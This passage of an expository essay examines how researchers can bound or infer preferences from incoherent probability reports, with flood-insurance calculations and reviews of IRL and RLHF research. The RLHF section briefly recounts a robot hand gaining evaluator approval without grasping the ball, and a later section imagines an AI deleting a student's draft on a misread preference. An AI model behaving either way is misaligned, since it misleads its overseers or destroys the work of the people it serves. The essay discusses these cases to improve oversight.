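The two-stage method fails for the homeowner. None of her answers (12, 18 and 22%) is a multiple of 5, so it would class her as rounding to the nearest whole point and assign the intervals 11.5 to 12.5, 17.5 to 18.5 and 21.5 to 22.5. Her chances of a river flood and a rain flood would then add up to at least 29%, while her chance of any flood would be at most 22.5%. No coherent belief fits all three intervals, so the set of possible values of L is empty. This means that at least one of the assumptions about her is false,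 not that she has no preferences.

Someone who rounds more coarsely might pass the same test. Suppose a woman who habitually rounds to the nearest 5 says 10% for a river flood, 15% for a rain flood and 20% for any flood, and would also pay $330. Her answers are incoherent at face value. But her rounding intervals allow the parts to add up to between 20 and 30%, and the whole to be between 17.5 and 22.5%, so her answers are consistent with a coherent belief that the chance of any flood is between 20 and 22.5%. Her L is then between $1,467 and $1,650. Requiring coherence lowers the upper bound, since her any-flood interval alone would have allowed values up to $1,886.

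For the homeowner, the researcher has to allow larger errors than rounding can explain. Say that each answer may differ from her belief by at most e. Her chances for the two kinds of flood then add up to at least 0.30 − 2e, and her chance of any flood is at most 0.22 + e. Both can hold only if

0.30 − 2e ≤ 0.22 + e, so e ≥ 0.0267.

If she has a coherent belief, at least one of her answers differs from it by 0.0267 or more, whatever the cause. The table shows how L depends on the allowance. The values in the last column require only that she acted on some probability within e of her any-flood answer, not that her belief is coherent.

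| Allowance for each answer (e) | Chance of any flood, if coherent | L, if coherent | L, from the any-flood answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | None fits | None fits | $1,435 to $1,571 |
| 0.0267 | 0.247 | $1,338 | $1,338 to $1,707 |
| 0.05 | 0.20 to 0.27 | $1,222 to $1,650 | $1,222 to $1,941 |
| 0.073 | 0.154 to 0.293 | $1,126 to $2,143 | $1,126 to $2,245 |
| 0.18 | 0.04 to 0.40 | $825 to $8,250 | $825 to $8,250 |

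Only one belief fits within the smallest workable allowance. It is also the least-squares answer, since both methods spread the contradiction equally over the three reports. An allowance of 0.05 includes the face-value answer of $1,500 but not $1,100, which requires 0.08. An allowance of 0.073 is just enough to include the beliefs recovered with Costello and Watts's noise model, and therefore its L of $1,980. The ranges extend mostly upwards because a given error changes L more when the probability is small.

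### The general calculation

The same calculation works for any number of reports. List the outcomes that could occur, here a river flood, a rain flood and a dry year, and call their unknown probabilities π₁, π₂ and so on. Let rⱼ be the person's report for event j and eⱼ the allowance for it. The researcher looks for the smallest and largest possible values of

P(insured event) = the sum of πᵢ over the outcomes in which it happens

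subject to two conditions:

- every πᵢ is at least 0, and together they add up to 1;
- for each report, the sum of πᵢ over the outcomes in event j lies between rⱼ − eⱼ and rⱼ + eⱼ.

This is a linear program, which computers solve quickly unless the list of outcomes is enormous. The researcher finds the smallest common allowance by treating e as one more unknown and minimising it. Dividing the insurance limit by the largest and smallest probabilities then gives the range for L.

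More unknown preferences make the problem harder, because each is multiplied by an unknown probability. If river floods and rain floods do different amounts of harm, the homeowner's $330 limit is the chance of a river flood times its harm, plus the chance of a rain flood times its harm. The researcher can still test one pair of harms at a time. With an allowance of 0.05, harms of $1,000 for a river flood and $1,800 for a rain flood imply an expected harm between $304 and $430, which is consistent with her limit. Harms of $1,000 and $2,500 imply at least $395, which is too high.

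### How can a researcher defend an allowance?

Her three answers can show that an allowance is too small, but not that it is large enough. The neighbour's answers of 0.12, 0.18 and 0.30 add up without any allowance, but he might still have misreported all three.

When everyone is given the same allowance, more contradictory answers produce a narrower range, until the set becomes empty. At 0.05, the neighbour's chance of any flood could be anywhere from 0.25 to 0.35, a range of 10 points, while the homeowner's range is 7 points. Somebody who said 0.12, 0.18 and 0.15 would get a single value, 0.20. A very narrow range for a very incoherent person therefore means that the allowance is nearly too small for them, not that we know their beliefs well.

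Other evidence about the person would be a better basis for the allowance. A researcher could ask the homeowner about several other families of events and work out the smallest workable allowance for each. If one family of events needs an allowance of 0.06, it's hard to argue that 0.03 is enough for floods, unless she knows much more about floods.

Follow-up questions can help too. In the dementia study by Giustinelli and colleagues, people who settled on a single number after these questions had at first tended to overstate very small probabilities and understate large ones. If that applies to floods, the allowance for a low report should reach further down than up, and this asymmetry can matter as much as the allowance's size. Letting each of the homeowner's answers be up to 0.07 too high but only 0.03 too low would put L between $1,320 and $2,063.

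Under models of noisy judgement, the allowance might need to be much larger. In one such model, the Bayesian sampler, the standard deviation of the homeowner's repeated answers could be about 0.18. With an allowance of that size, L could be anywhere between $825 and $8,250. This range is discouragingly wide, but it would fairly reflect how little three such answers reveal.

When no single allowance is convincing, the researcher can report how large it would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Pumps that stop a certain flood for $1,000 are worth buying for every coherent belief until the allowance reaches 0.11, about four times the minimum. At $1,300, the same conclusion fails once the allowance passes 0.034. A reader who thinks people often misreport by 5 points can accept the first result and reject the second without agreeing on an exact allowance. (What to do when the range for L includes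 the price of the pumps is a question about acting on preferences, not inferring them.)

### Bounds from many people's choices

The homeowner told the interviewer the most she would pay, but researchers often see only whether someone bought a policy at the offered price. They can still get bounds from moment inequalities, which are statements that some average must be at least, or at most, a certain amount.

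Suppose an insurer offers a town full cover at $300, and everyone there has the same L. Each buyer's probability multiplied by L must be at least $300, so the buyers' average probability multiplied by L must also be at least $300. We have only an interval for each person's probability. If the upper ends of the buyers' intervals average 0.30, L is at least $300/0.30, or $1,000. If the lower ends for the people who refused average 0.15, L is at most $300/0.15, or $2,000. Offers at other prices add more inequalities, and the researcher keeps the values of L that satisfy all of them.

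This simple version fails if people have other reasons to buy. For example, if a mortgage lender requires cover, some people will buy it even though they think a flood very unlikely. In *Accounting for Expectational and Structural Error in Binary Choice Problems*, Dickstein and Morales (2013) devised inequalities that allow for both influences the researcher can't see and errors in people's expectations. They applied them to Chilean customs records to estimate firms' fixed costs of entering a new export market.

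Dickstein and Morales have no reports of what the firms expected. They assume rational expectations, meaning that each outcome equals what the firm expected plus a surprise that averages zero, so they can use outcomes in place of the missing beliefs. That wouldn't work for people like the homeowner, whose stated chance of a flood is twice what the local records suggest.

The assumption can fail even when people are right on average. *Rationalizing Rational Expectations* (D'Haultfoeuille, Gaillac and Maurel, 2020) starts from the fact that actual earnings include surprises and predicted earnings don't. If people predict rationally, actual earnings must therefore be more spread out than predictions, in a sense that can be written as a long list of moment inequalities. American household heads predicted their earnings about correctly on average, but the test rejected rational expectations at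 the 1% level. It rejected them for people without a college degree but not for graduates. For a yes-or-no event such as a flood, the test can only compare the average report with how often the event happens, so it would miss errors that cancel across people.

### What happens when reports are only approximate?

Economists can also use reports without treating them as beliefs. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, study how poor health affects retirement. They know what people in poor health did, but not what people in good health would have done if they had been ill. Survey respondents say how likely they would be to work if their health were good or poor. Méango and colleagues use these answers to sort people into types, then compare people of the same type. This works even if everyone exaggerates, as long as different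 types give different answers.

They then ask what happens if an answer reveals only a bracket, such as 20 to 40%, because the person rounded it or the survey offered brackets. Under this weaker assumption, the bounds go back to what they would have been with no reports, except in brackets where everybody in poor health made the same decision. This is true however narrow the brackets are, because people in good and poor health might fall at different points within a bracket, and the assumptions don't imply that people with slightly different answers behave alike.

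The reports become informative again if we also assume that people who state a higher chance of retiring are at least as likely to retire as those who state a lower one. Few people would object to this assumption, and it means that behaviour in the neighbouring brackets limits what can happen in each one.

Méango and colleagues show how much each assumption adds in a simulation where exact reports come from one survey and decisions from another. Decisions alone narrowed the probability of retiring only to a range 50 percentage points wide. Adding the reports and people's gender cut the range to 33 points. It fell to between 8 and 10 points under the further assumptions that the reports predict decisions reasonably well and that one background variable has no direct effect on retirement.

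These reports are about people's own future decisions, not events like floods, and the study doesn't deal with incoherence. But it still suggests what to expect if we loosen the assumptions about the homeowner's answers. A fixed allowance of 0.05 is already a fairly strong assumption, and the bounds on L would be much less useful without it.

### Sets of possible rewards

In inverse reinforcement learning, the counterpart of the identified set is the feasible reward set, which contains every reward function that makes the observed behaviour the best available. Each alternative adds the condition that it would have been worth no more to the person than what they did. These conditions are linear in the rewards, so finding a reward function that satisfies them is also a linear program. But they assume that the person made no mistakes.

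*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) relaxes this in much the same way as the allowance e does. For each person observed, the researcher specifies a limit, ε, on how far their behaviour falls short of the best possible, then keeps the rewards under which everyone stays within their limit. Adding people can only shrink this set of rewards. Kim and colleagues prove that if the limits are generous enough not to exclude the true rewards, and the people differ in the right ways, the truly optimal behaviour is at least nearly optimal under every remaining reward, even if nobody observed is close to optimal. They also construct cases in which two standard methods, which pick the single best-fitting reward, stay badly wrong while the error bound for Kim and colleagues' method becomes arbitrarily small.

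The proof requires some of the declared limits to be nearly exact, because a limit that is far too generous rules out very little. The set also always contains a useless reward function that assigns the same value to everything, under which no behaviour is a mistake. The researcher therefore needs another principle to choose within the set.

Kim and colleagues don't discuss mistaken or incoherent beliefs, but ε limits the total shortfall whatever its cause, so it could in principle allow for them. However, ε is hard to choose. Suppose the real chance of a flood is 0.11, the homeowner's L is $1,500, and she buys cover at $300 but refuses it at $360. Cover was worth only $165 to her, so buying it was a $135 mistake. A researcher who allows no mistakes will conclude that L is between 300/0.11 and 360/0.11, or $2,727 to $3,273, and miss the true value. Allowing mistakes of up to $135 widens the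 range to $1,500 to $4,500, which only just includes it. But the researcher can't know that her mistake cost $135 without already knowing L. An allowance for error in her reported probabilities avoids this circularity because it doesn't depend on what a flood would cost her.

Behaviour also leaves rewards ambiguous when the researcher's model of it is exactly right. Skalse and Abate prove that if a person chooses by softmax, only two kinds of change to the rewards leave behaviour the same. One is reward shaping, which can move the harm of a flood back to the decision before it. The other shifts reward between the possible outcomes of an action while keeping the average the same. Neither matters if the environment stays the same, because all the rewards that fit the behaviour rank every policy in the same order. But if the probability of any outcome changes, even slightly and in only one situation,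 some of these rewards disagree about policies as much as two rewards can. A change in the discount factor has the same effect in all but trivial environments.

A tiny change can do this because some of the remaining rewards are extreme. If p is 0.22, a flood could cost the homeowner $1,500 + 0.78k and a dry year −0.22k, for any number k, and going without cover would still cost her $330 on average. If p rises to 0.23, the average becomes $345 + 0.01k. The disagreement has no limit because k can be any number. Going without cover now costs her $1,345 on average if k is 100,000, but benefits her by $655 on average if k is −100,000.

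Those values of k imply that a dry year either gains or costs her $22,000, which nobody would believe. If we assume only that an ordinary dry year gains or costs her at most $50, the expected cost at 0.23 is between about $343 and $347. So the theorem is a good reason to state such assumptions openly, but not to stop using inferred rewards in new conditions.

### Do the bounds hide assumptions of their own?

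Bounds are sometimes too wide to use, as in the table's row for 0.18. But a single estimate from the same data doesn't contain more information. It comes from an extra assumption, such as that all three errors are equally large, and a researcher who reports $1,338 should be able to say why that assumption is better than the alternatives. A wide range also shows what to measure next. At an allowance of 0.05, the upper limit of $1,650 comes from the river and rain answers and the lower limit of $1,222 from the any-flood answer, so better questions about the chance of any flood would settle whether the $1,300 pumps are worth buying.

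The more serious complaint is that bounds look cautious but depend on unexamined assumptions. The homeowner's ranges assume that her limit is exactly pL. If she dislikes risk and would pay up to 20% more than her expected harm, pL could be as low as $275, and the range at 0.05 becomes $1,019 to $1,650. This assumption is easy to relax once noticed.

The assumption of coherence is harder to relax. The calculation assumes that she contradicts herself only in what she reports, and that she acts on a coherent belief. The prices she would pay could show that this is false. If she would pay a total of $450 for separate river and rain cover but only $330 for flood cover, no coherent belief combined with a single L can produce those prices, however much error the researcher allows for in her answers.

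The researcher would then have to bound the probability she acted on without requiring it to be consistent with her other probabilities. If she acted on a probability within 0.05 of her any-flood answer, L is between $1,222 and $1,941. If she instead added her river and rain answers, errors of up to 0.05 in each could put the total anywhere from 0.20 to 0.40, and L between $825 and $1,650. Without knowing which she did, the researcher can conclude only that L is between $825 and $1,941.

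## Does modelling a person's particular bias recover their preferences?

The homeowner's answers leave a wide range for L, the harm of a flood, mainly because the researcher doesn't know which probability she used to set her $330 limit. A researcher who can describe her bias can work out how someone with that bias would choose, then reason backwards from her choices to her preferences. In simulations, this often works when the researcher assumes the right kind of bias. But there is little evidence from real people, and nearly all the models assume beliefs that are coherent but false.

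### Inferring the bias and the preference together

The researcher starts by listing the biases the homeowner might have and the values L might take. Each combination of the two predicts how she would choose. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each combination in the light of her choices:

P(bias, L | choices) ∝ P(choices | bias, L) × P(bias, L)

The last term is how probable the combination seemed beforehand, and ∝ means the researcher rescales the results to add up to 1.

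Suppose she believes exactly what she reported. When she prices flood cover, she uses either her any-flood answer of 0.22 or the sum of the parts, 0.30. Let L be either $1,100 or $1,500, with all four combinations of probability and L equally likely at first.

| How she prices flood cover | L | Her limit for flood cover | Her limits for river and rain cover, added up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses 0.22 | $1,500 | $330 | $450 |
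| Uses 0.22 | $1,100 | $242 | $330 |
| Adds the parts | $1,500 | $450 | $450 |
| Adds the parts | $1,100 | $330 | $330 |

Her $330 limit rules out the two middle rows. The first and last rows predict it equally well, so each now has a probability of 50%. More offers of flood cover wouldn't change that.

### The separate-cover test

Offering her river cover and rain cover as separate policies would show whether L is $1,500 or $1,100, if she prices each policy by the probability she reported for it. She would pay up to $180 + $270 = $450 for both if L is $1,500, and up to $132 + $198 = $330 if L is $1,100.

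Her answers don't have to be exact. Suppose the total she names varies around the predicted one with a standard deviation of $40, and she says $430. That answer is about 20 times as likely if L is $1,500 as if L is $1,100, so the probability of $1,500 rises from 50% to 95%. The researcher could also use her purchases instead of her limits. At prices of $150 for river cover and $230 for rain cover, she should buy both policies if L is $1,500 and neither if L is $1,100.

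This is a good test because the two accounts predict different choices, whereas they predict the same choice for cover against half the loss. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) applies the same idea to planning, choosing environments in which people's behaviour will reveal the most about the limits on their thinking.

The test can't detect a bias that scales all her probabilities equally, because a different L would produce the same prices. The total price alone can also fail to distinguish a bias from a different L. Under Costello and Watts's noise model, she would pay $330 for the two policies, the same as if L were $1,100, but she would split it differently between river and rain. The researcher should therefore look at each price as well as the total.

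### False beliefs and temptation

Evans and colleagues used joint inference on imaginary people choosing where to eat. Their model has five unknowns: what the person values, what she believes at the start, how noisy her choices are, how steeply she discounts the future, and whether she foresees her own temptations. They estimated these by applying Bayes' rule over a grid of possible values, treating every value in the allowed range as equally likely at first.

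The discounting is hyperbolic, so a reward d steps away counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value. Someone who discounts like this can prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, then change her mind on the 30th day and take the $100. A "naive" person doesn't expect this change, while a "sophisticated" one takes it into account when planning.

In one example, Alice sets off for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts from the start, she could have gone to a nearer branch. Under the model, she is either naive or choosing very noisily. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the doughnuts, because she set off for it, but not by enough to resist them as she passed the shop. If the researcher isn't sure what she believed, another explanation is that she didn't know the nearer branch was open.

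Modelling temptation can reverse the inferred preference. When a diner went to the doughnut shop on two days out of three, a model that included temptation gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the cafe. A model without temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts.

Nobody can check what an imaginary diner wants, so Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. In the first experiment, 120 people learned that the diner knew the area and had chosen the cafe before. They rated giving in to temptation, or avoiding it, as the most plausible explanation of her route. In the second, 71 people saw a route without this background and wrote their own explanations. The same three kinds of explanation ranked as most likely for the model and the judges, with false beliefs and simple preferences above temptation in both rankings. In the third, 50 people saw the three days of choices,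 and 54% said the diner preferred the cafe.

The first two results suggest that the model's inferences are much like people's. The third is weak, because 54% of 50 people is 27, close to an even split. In any case, the judges could share the model's mistakes, and Evans and colleagues say that finding a better standard is a priority.

Evans and colleagues call their diners "inconsistent" because they change their minds over time. The diners' beliefs can be false but are always coherent. However, each diner is a short computer program, so a researcher can add another bias by rewriting a few lines. The table for the homeowner adds incoherent beliefs, which Evans and colleagues didn't test.

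Related models also assume that people's beliefs are coherent. Rawat and Rust describe Bayesian theory of mind, a tradition in cognitive science that treats people as planners acting on possibly false beliefs. They also describe models of rational inattention, in which learning about the world has a cost. These models aim to recover both people's rewards and that cost from their choices.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) applies joint inference to AI systems playing games. A model that contributes little to a shared pot may care little about the other players, fail to plan ahead or discount future benefits. The method samples combinations of preferences and decision flaws in proportion to their probability, then keeps only the preferences, so their spread includes the uncertainty about the flaws. For the homeowner before the separate-cover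 test, half the samples would have an L of $1,500 and half $1,100, and the average of $1,300 would match neither. The method takes the player's beliefs about the game and its partner as given, so it doesn't deal with errors in those beliefs.

### Learning beliefs from tasks with known goals

A person's beliefs are easier to infer from their choices when we know what they are trying to do. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) use this to learn people's mistaken beliefs about what their actions do. They start with tasks whose rewards they know and search for beliefs that would make the person's actions nearly optimal. They then keep those beliefs fixed and infer the rewards in new tasks.

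Watching a person do a single task isn't enough to learn their beliefs. If someone is trying to reach a flag, the belief that every action leads straight to the flag would explain anything they do. Reddy and colleagues reduce this problem by watching the same person do several tasks and favouring beliefs that resemble how the world works.

In a simulated grid world, standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to learn the rewards of people with mistaken beliefs, while a method that learned the beliefs first learned the rewards accurately. Estimating beliefs and rewards jointly did better than guessing but much worse than learning the beliefs first. Joint estimation is therefore not always the best approach if some of the person's goals are already clear.

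Reddy and colleagues also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander. The players seemed to underestimate gravity, and a slower version of the game explained their moves better than the real one did. A program used this slower version to work out where each player meant to go next, then chose the thrusters that would take them there in the real game. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale. This is good evidence that the learned beliefs were useful. But the players' overall goal was to land between two flags, so the study didn't test whether the method can discover what a real person wants.

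These beliefs are coherent but false, since they give each action a single distribution over what happens next. To extend the method to the homeowner, the researcher could use tickets that pay $100 after a flood. If she would pay $22 for a "flood ticket" but $30 for a "river or rain ticket", the researcher would learn two probabilities and which description leads to each. (The old problem remains that $100 may be worth more to her after a flood.)

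### Learning how a person plans

When a person's bias is unknown, a researcher could try to learn it from data. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to act as the person's planner, which turns a description of a situation and a reward function into behaviour. They then searched for the rewards that would make this planner produce the person's behaviour.

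The researchers had to make assumptions because Armstrong and Mindermann had proved that a completely flexible planner is compatible with any reward. They assumed that people plan in the same way in similar situations, and also either that the researcher already knows the rewards in some tasks or that the person is close to choosing perfectly. For the second option, they first trained the network to imitate a perfect planner, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

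They tested both versions on simulated people navigating small grids, using 8,000 demonstrations. The table shows how much reward an assistant could earn for the person by acting on the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum. An overconfident person overestimates the probability of an action's most likely result.

| Simulated person | Assume perfect choice | Assume softmax | Learn the planner, some rewards known | Learn the planner, no rewards known |
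|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 12 types | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% | 86.7% |
| Overconfident, with noisy choices | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% | 86.3% |
| Naive about temptation, with noisy choices | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 75.8% |

Learning the planner worked better on average than either fixed assumption. The gains were largest for people who were subject to temptation and chose noisily. For overconfident people, who have mistaken beliefs, learning was at best slightly better than the better fixed assumption and sometimes worse. The network also planned imprecisely. When a simulated person chose perfectly, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the possible reward, compared with 86.9% for a network trained on tasks with known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. They expected better networks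 to help, and the experiments are from 2019, so the measured loss may be out of date.

The overconfident people's beliefs are coherent but false. A learned planner does not require coherence, but it could capture the homeowner's bias only if the researcher included the wording of the choice in its input. The network receives a description of the world without that wording, so "flood cover" and "river and rain cover" would be the same input, and it would have to predict the same price for both.

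### Forgetting and overlooking things

Two recent models explain mistaken beliefs by the limits of memory and attention. In the first, from *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025), people apply Bayes' rule correctly to a faulty memory. For example, they might look for a phone in the wrong rooms because they have forgotten where they last used it.

In the test, a simulated person in a T-shaped maze has to look at an object in one room, remember it and walk to the matching object at the end of one arm. At every step, each memory of the object has a chance θ of disappearing. With perfect memory (θ = 0), the person looks once and walks to the matching object. At θ = 0.4, they look for longer, and at θ = 0.7, they forget and go back to check. At θ = 1, they guess without looking.

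To infer θ, an observer keeps a set of candidate values and, for each one, many guesses about what the person remembers. After every step, the observer gives more weight to the candidates that made the person's latest move likely. After 100 steps, the average error in θ was 0.0087 on a scale from 0 to 1. A simulated assistant that used these estimates learned to leave people with good memories alone, remind moderately forgetful people of what they had seen, and tell very forgetful people which way to go.

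The observer knew what the person wanted, how the maze worked and what form the forgetting took, so the experiment shows that the method can recover a bias but doesn't test whether it can recover a preference. The person's beliefs are coherent at any one moment, though they can change without new evidence when a memory fades.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models people as planning well but leaving things out. A driver considers only some of the objects on the road, balancing how much each one would improve the plan against the effort of thinking about it. She may also habitually notice or ignore certain objects, such as ice if she learned to drive in southern California. The observer calculates how likely the driver's route is for each set of objects she might have considered, then finds the habits that best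 explain the route.

Banerjee and colleagues simulated 1,000 drivers on small grids with ice, traffic cones and parked cars. They recovered habits of ignoring ice or cones well, but habits of ignoring parked cars less well. Hitting a parked car carries such a large penalty that nearly every driver watches for parked cars, so the habit has little effect on behaviour. They also recovered habits from 215 simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes, using the equivalent of 12 minutes of driving from each.

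They then gave standard IRL the true rewards and a route driven by someone who tended to ignore ice. They let it add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust the noise and the discount rate, but it still couldn't reproduce the driver's behaviour well. Its routes crossed only one of the two icy patches the driver crossed and sometimes didn't reach the goal. An unusual reward is therefore not always a good substitute for a bias, even when the aim is only to predict behaviour.

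This work also assumes known rewards and uses only simulated drivers. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (2023) deals with the harder case, in which the observer has to infer the rewards of someone who may have planned with a simplified version of the task. A driver who overlooks ice plans for a road without ice, so her beliefs are coherent but false.

Either model might be extended to explain incoherent reports by assuming that the question affects what a person remembers or notices. The homeowner may recall a blocked drain when asked about floods caused by rain, but not when asked about floods in general. Each answer could then come from a different coherent belief. *Support Theory* explains subadditivity in a similar way. However, neither study tests this extension, because memory in the maze doesn't depend on a question, and Banerjee and colleagues' drivers never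 change what they attend to during a journey.

### The beliefs of people who judge AI systems

People who train AI systems by giving feedback can also be wrong about what they are judging. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball, but evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes interpreting feedback as a judgment of what the evaluator believed had happened, so her approval of a grasp that never took place is still evidence that she wants the robot to grasp the ball.

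They describe behaviour by its features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. Then

true value = sum over features of (actual strength × how much she likes the feature)

evaluator's score = sum over features of (strength she believes × how much she likes the feature)

Suppose she gives 10 points to a video in which she thinks the hand grasped the ball, and 7 to one in which she thinks it grasped the ball and broke a vase. A grasp is then worth 10 to her and a broken vase −3. If the hand in the first video never touched the ball, that video's true value is 0. But if no video had made her think a vase was broken, her scores wouldn't show how much she minds broken vases. Lang and Forré prove that if scaling and adding together the combinations of features she believes in can produce every combination that really occurs, her scores determine the value of everything the AI system can do.

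Lang and Forré's model is the only one of these that allows incoherent beliefs. They find it unrealistic to assume, as *When Your AIs Deceive You* does, that evaluators form a probability distribution over everything that might have happened. They replace the distribution with feature strengths that don't have to obey the rules of probability. For the homeowner, "flood cover" could have a strength of 0.22 and "river and rain cover" a strength of 0.30, although the two protect her equally. Limits of $330 and $450 would then both give an L of $1,500. This calculation works only if the researcher knows which strength goes with which description, and Lang and Forré don't discuss incoherent beliefs.

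They accept that nobody can specify an evaluator's beliefs exactly. They show that another model of those beliefs can replace the true one if it can represent every set of values and scores that the true model allows, and if the scores still determine the values. They suggest building such a model from the internal features of a large AI system, but they haven't tried it. Meeting one condition makes the other harder to meet, because a model with more features is more likely to include the evaluator's own but needs more feedback to determine how much she likes each one.

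Evaluators also have beliefs about what an AI system will do next. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues changed these beliefs and tested the effect on people's preferences. Before comparing 15 pairs of driving clips, some participants watched a self-driving car drive well, others watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third group saw neither video. Each pair contained a clip of faster driving and a clip of more cautious driving, both legal.

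Participants who had seen the crash chose the cautious clips more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from participants who had seen no video. The analysis covered only 138 of the 259 participants, and only the answers in which they were extremely confident. Still, the result is direct evidence from real people that beliefs affect preference labels.

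The result has the same problem as the product of p and L. Someone who chooses the cautious clip may care a great deal about avoiding crashes, or may think this car is likely to crash. A system that ignores the second possibility will overestimate how much people value caution. The paper's model represents the evaluator's belief as a policy she imagines the car will follow, so the belief is coherent but may be false. The study didn't collect probabilities from participants or infer what they valued.

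Its proposed remedy is to correct the evaluators' beliefs by showing them what the system can do. In a simulated grid with cliffs, accurate beliefs usually led to better training. When the agent moved at random half the time, training on labels from someone who knew this gave an average return of −7.36, compared with −8.45 for labels from someone who thought it never moved at random. But when it moved at random a tenth of the time, labels based on that overconfident belief did better than labels based on accurate beliefs (3.11 against 1.47).

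### When the bias model is wrong or too flexible

A researcher who assumes the wrong bias can misread a mistake as a preference. Shah and colleagues imagine a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and loses sleep over it but misses the deadline anyway. The student underestimated the work. A researcher who attributes the missed deadline to impatience might conclude that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and an AI system acting on that conclusion might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

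The model doesn't have to be exact. In simulations by Chan and colleagues, observers who assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often inferred rewards much better than those who assumed softmax. This was true even of observers who assumed the wrong kind of short-sightedness. Likewise, suppose the homeowner in the flood example adds the parts and her L is $1,100. A researcher who knows that she adds them, but thinks they sum to 0.28 instead of 0.30, will infer $1,179. One who thinks she used 0.22 will infer $1,500.

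Allowing for every bias she could have can make her preferences harder to infer, because a more flexible model can explain the same choices in more ways. If she pays $450 for the two separate policies, L could still be $1,100, provided she adds the parts and would pay $60 extra for each policy because she likes being protected against a named danger. Offering cover for half the loss would test this, because she should still pay the full $60 extra for each policy. But a model that let the extra amount differ between policies would fit whatever she paid.

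A model can predict a person's choices well and still learn almost nothing about their preferences. Shah and colleagues trained the planner and rewards together, with and without starting from a perfect planner. The version that didn't start from one predicted 72.4% of a perfect chooser's moves in new layouts, compared with 63.6% for the version that did. But acting on the rewards it inferred earned only 2.6% of the maximum, compared with 88.5% for the other version.

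The researcher therefore can't choose a bias model for the homeowner only by how well it predicts the prices she will pay. The researcher could also ask her how she arrived at $330, or test whether she also inflates the parts when she judges other kinds of events.

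## Can preferences be measured if beliefs are not probabilities at all?

In some decision theories, the homeowner values outcomes consistently, but the weights she gives to events can break the rules of probability. A researcher can measure how much she values outcomes without knowing the weights, by asking questions in which the weights cancel. This works only if an event keeps the same weight from one question to the next. In one large experiment, about half of the careful participants gave answers suggesting that their weights changed.

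### Weights that don't add up

The best-known of these theories is Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler (1989), in *Subjective Probability and Expected Utility without Additivity*, derived from assumptions about preferences. A person gives each event a weight between 0 and 1. An event can't weigh less than another event it contains, but the weights of an event and its opposite don't have to add up to 1. For a bet with two outcomes,

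value = W × u(better outcome) + (1 − W) × u(worse outcome)

where W is the weight of the event that brings the better outcome.

Suppose the homeowner gives a flood a weight of 0.22 and a dry year a weight of 0.74. A ticket that pays $100 after a flood is worth $22 to her, and one that pays $100 in a dry year is worth $74. Together the two tickets pay $100 whatever happens, but the values she gives them separately add up to $96.

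Insurance brings in the other weight. If she goes without cover, the dry year is the better outcome. Its weight is 0.74, which leaves 0.26 for a flood. Her $330 limit therefore equals 0.26 × L, and L, the harm of a flood, is $1,269. A researcher who divided by 0.22, the weight from the flood ticket, would get $1,500. (This assumes that she values the ticket on its own. If she thought of it as compensation for flood damage, it would be worth $26 to her.)

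Schmeidler's theory covers the Ellsberg paradox, in which people would rather bet on a box with equal numbers of red and black balls than on a box with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. No probabilities for the unknown box can explain this, because red and black can't both have a chance below one half, but the theory allows both colours to have weights below one half.

Under expected utility, someone who prefers one option to another must still prefer it after a researcher mixes both with the same third option. Schmeidler requires this only when the three options are comonotonic, meaning that no state has a better outcome than another under one option but a worse outcome under a different one. He proved that preferences meeting this condition and some standard ones fit exactly one set of weights. These preferences also determine utilities as fully as under expected utility, leaving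 only the zero and the unit to choose. One of the standard conditions is that an outcome is worth the same in every state, which would fail if a flood changed what the outcome was worth.

### Weights that depend on the description

Choquet weights attach to events, however they are described, so two descriptions of the same insurance, such as "flood cover" and "river and rain cover", must have the same value. *Framing Contingencies* (Ahn and Ergin, 2010) drops this requirement in its theory of partition-dependent expected utility. In one of its examples, patients with a health policy pay the first $500 of any surgery. A second policy lists the same $500 charge separately for a laminotomy (a back operation) and for any other surgery. The two policies give the same cover, but a buyer who had never thought about laminotomies might pay more for the second.

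In this theory, each event has a weight v, and its probability is its share of the total weight of the events on the list in front of the person:

probability of an event = v(event) / sum of v over all the listed events

Suppose the homeowner's weights are 0.12 for a river flood, 0.18 for a rain flood, 0.22 for a flood and 0.78 for a dry year, and L is $1,500. If the policy mentions only "a flood", her probability is 0.22 and her limit is $330. If it lists the two causes, her probability is 0.30/1.08, or 0.278, and her limit is $417. That is less than the $450 she would pay if she added her reports, because the probabilities within each list must add to 1. A researcher who sees a limit of $330 without knowing which list she had in mind can't tell whether L is $1,500 or $1,188.

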